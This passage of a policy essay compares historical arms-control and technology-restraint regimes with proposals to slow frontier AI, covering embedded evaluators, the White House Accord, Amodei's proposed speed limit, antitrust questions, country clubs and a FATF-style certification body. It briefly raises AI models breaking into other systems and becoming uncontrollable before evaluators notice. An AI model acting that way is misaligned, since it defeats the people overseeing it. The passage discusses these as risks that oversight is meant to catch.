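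The plan's other weakness was that it favored the country in the lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will probably take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's advantage. MIRI's treaty and the hardwired pause would both preserve an American lead. But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, whereas China already has models only months behind the best American ones, so a freeze would put China at less of a disadvantage.

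### Fewer nuclear powers than expected

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 to 25 later in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine countries have them today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual assessment by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute.

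The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, usually gets much of the credit. Five nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they get access to civilian nuclear technology, monitored by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A history from Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, points out that the American advisers of 1946 thought inspection was a poor method of control. Inspection has worked better than they expected, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

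Kennedy's forecast is a weak measure of what the treaty achieved, because he was worried about slow progress towards a nuclear test ban and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that could have built a bomb also had American or Soviet protection as a substitute. Some governments wanted nuclear weapons enough to stay outside the treaty or leave it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

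The NPT also did little to restrain the leading nuclear powers. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous models from spreading, which could succeed without slowing frontier AI at all.

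The treaty is now under strain. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The last obstacle was a dispute over Iran, which had stopped cooperating with the IAEA after American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that the lawmakers complained that inspections were being used to choose targets. In November the Iranian government said that it had not decided to leave, according to Profile's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*. Iran has its own reasons to blame the inspectors, because the IAEA had found it in breach of its obligations. But a country that let foreigners map its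 data centers would have a similar worry if its rivals had threatened to sabotage them.

### Arms cuts and what became of them

The superpowers began to make serious cuts to their arsenals only after they accepted inspectors on their own soil. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for years. This is the nearest precedent for placing inspectors inside AI companies, but the INF inspectors only had to count and measure missiles, not read the designers' notes.

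The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended the method to long-range weapons. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls it perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. By January 2026 the world's stockpile had fallen to about 12,200 warheads, although the end of the Cold War probably did as much as the treaties to reduce it.

Most of this system is now gone. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START, a 2010 successor that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October the two countries had no informal limits and were not discussing new ones, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. Russia had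 offered to keep New START's limits for a while, but the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China's was growing.

China has about 620 nuclear warheads. SIPRI calculates that even if China passed 1,000 by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States. China still helped to end the last nuclear limits between those two countries. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem with whichever country came third, and much sooner, because a follower in AI can close the gap in months.

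The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted things governments could measure, such as the size of warships and their guns, and it covered ships that nobody had built yet. It capped each navy's total battleship tonnage but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. A limit on training compute could similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms and longer inference. Several countries broke the naval treaty in spirit or outright, and it lapsed after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

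### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties, almost as many as the NPT, but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, partly inside an organization that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products.

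Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention but could not confirm it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 a senior scientist defected to Britain and described the weapons program he had worked in. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

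The Soviet case should lower expectations of whistleblowers. The program employed tens of thousands of people. If each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, as in the earlier illustration for AI projects, somebody would almost certainly have exposed it within months. Instead, about 15 years passed before a senior insider reached the West, because few workers knew the program's whole purpose and fewer could leave the country. An AI project in a closed state could probably stay secret long enough to matter.

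*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied and constrained bad actors. The rules clearly failed to constrain the Soviet biological weapons program. The claim about advantages is more plausible in this case, since the United States still had nuclear weapons and lost little by giving up biological ones. A country that kept an AI agreement while its rival cheated might have nothing equivalent to fall back on.

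### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. All 198 parties to the underlying convention have joined the protocol, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally targeted.

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped buying products that contained them. Staying out therefore meant losing customers. Economists have since borrowed this idea for "climate clubs". Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and money from a shared fund. Companies also had substitutes to sell, including DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which announced in 1988 that it would leave the CFC business. Some of these substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases,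 so governments later had to restrict them too.

Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports its own production of CFCs, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists can't detect a secret AI training run this way.

Timing also helped. In 1985, governments signed a convention that committed them to research but imposed no limits. Two months later, British scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, and governments agreed to limits in 1987. Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential, so an AI agreement would need limits from the start.

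### When scientists restrain themselves

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar, in California. They let most of the research continue under safety guidelines but kept some experiments off limits. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that researchers may voluntarily accept bans when they face unfamiliar threats.

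Asilomar is better evidence for a short pause than for a long one. The halt lasted about seven months, in a small field with few commercial products, and public funding bodies soon made the guidelines a condition of their grants. Frontier AI researchers, by contrast, mostly work for companies that are racing one another. An earlier attempt at restraint went worse. Shortly before nuclear fission research became a race to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their work secret, but he had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to one study in Hatz's review.

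Restraint on editing the genes of human embryos has been more durable. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries barely pursue genetic changes to humans, although she thinks these could make a country more competitive and knows of no explicit coordination against them. However, governments give up little by waiting, because any national advantage would take decades to appear and parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can often screen embryos instead.

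### How does frontier AI compare?

Five conditions recur in these cases, though no success had all of them to the same degree:

| Condition | Earlier cases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Inspectors could count missiles; biological weapons plants looked like vaccine plants | Partly met: large data centers are easy to see, but small ones and research on algorithms are not |
| Few suppliers | A few chemical companies made most CFCs | Met for now: only ASML makes the best lithography machines, though China is building its own chip industry |
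| Modest economic value | CFCs were a small part of the chemical business | Not met: the chips in one data center may have cost up to $47 billion |
| Substitutes | New refrigerants; protection by a nuclear ally | Partly met: existing models and narrow AI cover many uses, but not the wish to be ahead |
| A shared scare | The ozone hole; the Cuban Missile Crisis | Weakly met: the Hugging Face attack alarmed AI companies more than it moved the two governments |

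The visibility score is the least certain of these because it will change. Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect while it needs 100,000 chips in one place, but would resemble biological weapons if it needed only a few hundred. The score for a shared scare could also change quickly. Historians in Hatz's review say that from 1944 to 1951, the shock of the bomb made governments consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Most of those proposals failed, so a scare may start negotiations that don't lead to an agreement.

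### Has anyone ever stopped a technology this valuable?

Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, describes a common view that military and economic competition gives countries strong incentives to develop powerful technologies despite the risks. On this view, earlier agreements don't apply to frontier AI because none has stopped the most advanced work on a technology of comparable commercial and military value. CFCs could be replaced, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the leading nuclear powers free to build weapons.

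In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that governments cannot control AI's inputs the way they can inspect centrifuges, because those inputs are spread across the world economy. He points out that SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. He is right about talent and algorithms but overstates how hard compute is to control, since Huawei is still far behind Nvidia.

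Among military technologies, missile defense is probably the best counterexample. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted both existing and future defenses, and it held for 30 years. But both sides then thought they would lose from a race to build defenses, because early ones worked poorly and each feared that its rival would respond by adding missiles. By 2002 the United States no longer thought so. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the United States wanted protection against smaller states, so it withdrew.

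Grace disputes the idea that valuable technologies are inevitable. She lists many that people have delayed over safety or ethics. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She adds that nobody has a good reason to build an unsafe superintelligence if it would ruin whoever built it. But this argument only restrains developers who believe it applies to them, and many think their own systems will be safe.

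The research group AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, has studied three cases in more detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
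| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and reactor accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

These sums are large enough to show that people sometimes forgo a technology despite its potential profit. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes this restraint to social norms, especially when regulation backs them up, and to lopsided incentives for regulators, who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Its main doubt is about who would have received the money. Cooling the planet would benefit everyone a little, whereas an AI company can charge for its model. The three technologies also would not have given one country a decisive military advantage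 over another.

Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition cut construction from about 1970. With fewer plants being built, the industry learned more slowly. AI Impacts is very unsure whether limits on the use of AI would have the same effect, because a laboratory may be able to build a dangerous system without selling much to the public.

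Norms may also be harder to establish now than earlier. Opposition among climate scientists held back research on geoengineering while the field was tiny, but a prominent journal editor broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI already has a huge research community with careers invested in it. AI Impacts also warns that even the restraint applied to nuclear power might not be enough, because nuclear risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

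## What can companies or a group of countries do without a global agreement?

Governments took years to negotiate most of these earlier agreements, but AI companies or a few countries could act much sooner, and some already have. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and postponed training its next model. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and several governments have promised to work together on testing models and reporting accidents. So far nobody has accepted a limit on the pace of frontier AI that anyone else could enforce.

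### What the employees asked for

"Pacing the Frontier," which AI company employees published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the first day's list, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Amodei and staff of smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines also signed.

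The signers turned to Washington because they accepted that no single lab could realistically slow down alone, Axios reported. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit any company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

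### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay begins with a step that one company can take alone. He wants every frontier developer to give a team from an outside group, such as METR, much the same access as its own employees. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

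Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with evaluators. The evaluators' access would be similar to the "whole-lab inspection" that Choussat and Khoja propose, but it should be much easier to arrange because no foreign government would be involved.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But an AI company could end a voluntary arrangement whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away. The public may also learn little of what evaluators see, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment suggest. Evaluators would be more useful if a law protected their access and let them publish their conclusions without the company's consent.

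### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Each company promised four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The first is technical controls, including checks that models do not break into other systems. An internal team tests the controls, an outside auditor tests them again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings. The signers did not choose a common auditor or testing method.

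The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have them meet by that date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

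Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

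None of the four layers limits the pace of development, and a company could meet every deadline while training models faster than before. This may explain why Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, could sign after resisting Amodei's call for pacing. The accord could still matter if the auditors find problems that companies have missed or hidden. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs government involvement to ensure safety and public trust.

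### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei asked for a law in his second essay, on November 30. Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, because he expects great benefits from it, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles in detail, and most go well beyond the accord:

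| Principle | What the law would require | Closest promise in the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training, internal use and release; public reports of serious incidents | Monitoring of models during training and deployment |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or approved outsiders, with official power to block a model | An auditor that the company hires, with no power to block anything |
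| Embedded evaluators | Access close to that of employees | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| Speed limit | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve its successors | None |
| Pacing | Official power to stop training or deployment if safety falls short of what a model's abilities require | None |

The speed limit is the most original of these. During the wait, people could study the new model while the company continued its research with older ones. The time lost would depend on how much the new model speeds up research. If it would double the speed, the company would lose 45 days, because 90 days of work with the old model would take only 45 with the new one. If it would raise the speed by only 20 percent, the company would lose 15 days. The limit would slow companies most when AI was speeding up research most, without anyone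 having to measure the acceleration.

Anthropic's own 14-day trial wait delays it much less, by seven days if the new model would double research speed and by a little over two if it would raise that speed by 20 percent. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its rate of improvement covered many months and more than one model. Therefore, Häggström's complaint that the company is barely slowing down seems fair for the 14-day wait, but less so for the longer one that Amodei wants governments to impose. A legal limit would also need a good definition of a "much stronger" model, or companies could divide a large advance into several small ones that required no wait.

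Anthropic has given up more time by moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment. It will last at least six weeks, almost half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in early December. But small-scale research continues, and the better methods it produces may make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

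Some American politicians consider all of this inadequate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (in the older sense), according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The article also reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances. The experts would be right if a model became uncontrollable before its evaluators noticed, since a 90-day study helps only if it can reveal the danger.

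### Can competitors agree to slow down?

If every company adopted the same waiting period, none would lose ground to the others. But US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products could look like one. On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

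The subscribers will have to prove that the companies actually agreed, and similar public statements are not normally enough. American law also generally protects companies that ask the government to regulate them, even when they ask together. A private deal in which laboratories promise one another to delay particular models is legally riskier.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of sharing test methods or accident reports, but it would probably do less for an agreement between companies to limit how fast they develop AI. Companies that want such a limit have a stronger legal position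 if they persuade Congress to impose it.

A company can copy a competitor's safety measures without any agreement, and Amodei's "race to the top" relies on this. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

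Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, sees that as the main problem. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that even its own safety standards are far too low (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). The method also seems better suited to evaluators and audits, which can help a company attract staff and customers, than to a long delay, which helps its competitors attract them.

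### Shareholders and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its share price rose about 5 percent on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from the Bulgarian site Actualno. The rise is weak evidence that investors will accept restraint, because the essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it used to buy, and shares of Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell on that news. Anthropic had also released two new frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, that same month. Investors' acceptance of restraint would be better tested if Anthropic held back a finished model while a competitor sold one just as good.

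Commercial pressure also makes people doubt the companies' motives. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from around 70 percent to about 30 percent in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, whereas GPT-5.5 costs $5. A slowdown that also bound China would preserve the lead that American companies still have.

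In *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, also raises the Fudan researchers' objection that a slowdown protects the leading companies, though he thinks concern for humanity may be involved too. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a partisan attack on the employees' statement, predicts that the signers would end up staffing the committee that set the pace. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the statement, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signer he knows is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said.

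He may well be right about the people he knows, but sincere people can still propose rules that help their employers, so the rules themselves are better evidence. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm even when they follow the law. A company mainly seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The proposed speed limit would also burden leading companies more than those behind them, because it applies to models that greatly advance the frontier. Lee's objection applies more to mandatory testing, which small developers may find harder to pay for.

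Another concern is the companies' influence over the design of regulation. In June and July, the heads of three leading American laboratories published plans that together form a complete system, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Amodei modeled mandatory testing on the US aviation regulator, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modeled his plan on FINRA, an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Company heads also proposed a US-led standards body to the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends accepting the offer and adding the enforcement it lacked.

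### How a club of countries works

Unlike companies, a group of countries can make it expensive for others to stay out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to do this for carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts, but the whole world shares the benefit, so each would rather let others make the cuts. In Nordhaus's club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, no group making serious cuts held together without penalties, but a small tariff could sustain a large group.

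Members of an AI club would accept limits on AI development and share chips, models and markets with each other. Suppose that accepting the limits costs a country $10 billion a year, and that the added safety from its own restraint is worth $2 billion. It benefits from the other members' restraint whether it joins or not, so without a penalty for staying out, it would lose $8 billion by joining. Now suppose that losing all access to foreign chips, models and customers would cost it $20 billion, and that losing part of that trade would cost proportionally less. If members control 30 percent of the trade, staying out costs $6 billion, so the country stays out. If they control more than 40 percent, staying out costs more than $8 billion, so it joins. Each country that joins increases the members' share of the trade, which makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

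The United States and China would be much harder to bring in. If the limits cost one of them a net $80 billion a year and complete exclusion would cost it only $60 billion, the threat of exclusion would not be enough to make it join. Clubs are therefore better at bringing in countries that might host a relocated laboratory or data center than at restraining the countries that already have the best models.

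Penalties can also hurt the members that impose them. A tariff brings in revenue, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sales, and its companies will lobby for exceptions.

Some of the countries that an agreement to slow AI would need already belong to a group with a different purpose. Fifteen countries have signed an American-led declaration called Pax Silica since December 2025, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles. The article lists Taiwan's factories, the Netherlands' lithography machines, South Korean memory and Japanese specialty chemicals among the supplies that American laboratories depend on. The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signers to prosperity and reliable supply. They share the benefits of AI without accepting limits on it, so governments would have to add those limits.

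Countries without frontier laboratories could also restrict which models enter their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want the European Union's members, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to admit only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). These countries could gain little by withholding computing power, because the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI capacity and China has 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

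### Certifying countries instead of companies

A group of countries needs a way to decide who is keeping its rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would judge whether each government's laws and regulators met a common standard, and leave governments to inspect companies. Members would not buy products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or sell those countries chips and other inputs. The plan covered only civilian AI because few governments would let outsiders judge their military projects.

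Trager returned to the idea on December 3, 2026, in a Foreign Affairs article that the Greek site Zougla published as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months. Members' laws would have to ban deploying models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside safety evaluations, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict oversight, with a means of stopping it.

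His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses countries and puts those that fall short on a gray list or a blacklist. Banks then avoid these countries, because after a mistake they could face enormous fines and lose the relationships they need to handle dollars. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It can also move quickly. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001.

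*„Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, covers Trager's ideas for rewards and reporting. Countries that met the standards would get access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals. Companies that rent out chips would watch for violations and report them, as banks report suspicious payments. If every member required this, providers would not have to fear losing customers to less watchful competitors. But Google and SpaceX run frontier models in their own data centers, so they would have to report their own violations.

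Trager says it would be easy to check whether a country had adopted the standards, because its laws are public. It is much harder to tell whether a regulator enforces them. For this reason, FATF sends assessors to interview officials and businesses, and an AI body would probably have to do the same. Trager accepts that his plan could not stop secret government projects without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

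He expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. Both would have to follow the same rules as everyone else, but they would also have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. Either could therefore block a decision to blacklist it, which may make the rules hard to enforce against them. Powerful countries are hard to punish even when others run the list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine had asked for that.

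Trager thinks that even if the United States and China stay out, the body could still restrain other countries and put pressure on American and Chinese companies that need foreign customers and supplies. The Netherlands could in theory withhold lithography machines, South Korea memory chips and Germany optics. However, FATF's penalties work largely because the United States supports them, while an AI body without the United States might have to penalize the United States itself. Washington could also retaliate, because the Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced lithography machines in San Diego. Threatening to keep unsafe models out of a country's market seems more credible than threatening to cut off American chipmaking, because a government can do it under its own consumer and safety laws.

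### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants, in person and by video, on November 9, 2026. They included leaders from Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

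The signers promise to develop a common way of evaluating advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

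The developers promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and the signers set no common limit on risk. The French presidency's statement mentions neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that countries could supervise models in different ways. The Paris Call does not propose a slowdown, but any later agreement would have to define a dangerous model, and standard test results would make that easier. Britain wants to put AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would at least bring the subject before the two governments that matter most, since the United States and China are both members.

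### Which of these could China join?

An agreement among democracies could grow into a global one if China had a reason to join. Amodei's plan gives it only a weak one, because he wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". A club's penalty gives outsiders a reason to join only if it ends when they accept the rules, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. In the earlier example, outsiders joined once members controlled 40 percent of the trade. If half the penalty remained after a country joined, members would need to control 80 percent.

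Beijing's reaction suggests this is a real problem. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, and Global Times, a state newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook. Western critics have made the same comparison. The Decoder titled its review of his June essay *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei could answer that democracies need a lead to slow down safely, and that China might cheat once it had the chips. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the controls, but keeping them makes his second step more likely to delay the third. A promise to relax some controls as inspectors confirmed Chinese compliance would make the two steps more compatible.

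Trager's standards body has the best chance of growing into a global agreement, because China could help write the rules and would gain customers for certified products. Embedded evaluators could also help if they learn to detect forbidden research while protecting trade secrets, because governments could give the same methods to international inspectors. Even the White House Accord might be useful in talks, since China's state broadcaster has demanded third-party audits of American developers. But China would want to see the findings, and the companies have not promised to publish them. The accord could also delay a wider agreement if Congress treated company promises as a substitute for law.

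China has started its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began work on July 29, 2026, and could write standards that compete with those of any Western-led group. A country that failed one group's tests could then turn to the other for chips, models and customers, so neither group could penalize it much for staying out.

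## What happens when one country restrains AI and others do not?

A country can restrain AI without joining any club or treaty, but it can't control how companies respond. They may move the restricted work abroad, apply the country's rules everywhere, or stop selling there. Their response depends largely on whether the rules cover building and running AI in the country or selling it to customers there.

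How much a country loses also depends on what it restrains. Most countries have no frontier laboratory, so they would lose little by banning frontier training, but the United States would lose its lead. Any country would lose something by banning the use of AI, and would lose more as AI improved.

### Most uneven adoption is not restraint

Microsoft publishes the most widely cited estimates of how many people use generative AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used it, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8 percent in the Global North (mostly rich countries) and 16.2 percent in the Global South. The table also includes figures from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and first-quarter figures from Microsoft (2026) and The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*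 (2026).

| Country | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 48.4% (first quarter) |
| France | 47.8% (first quarter) |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| China | 16.4% (first quarter) |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

(凤凰网 gives 70.1 percent for the Emirates, but that was the first-quarter figure.)

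Few of these differences come from a government's decision to restrain AI. Microsoft attributes the gap between rich and poor countries mainly to internet access, digital skills and electricity, and its *AI Diffusion Report* says nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Language matters too, since countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little training data, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 10.6 percentage points in late 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, though the ratio between the two regions' rates of use barely changed.

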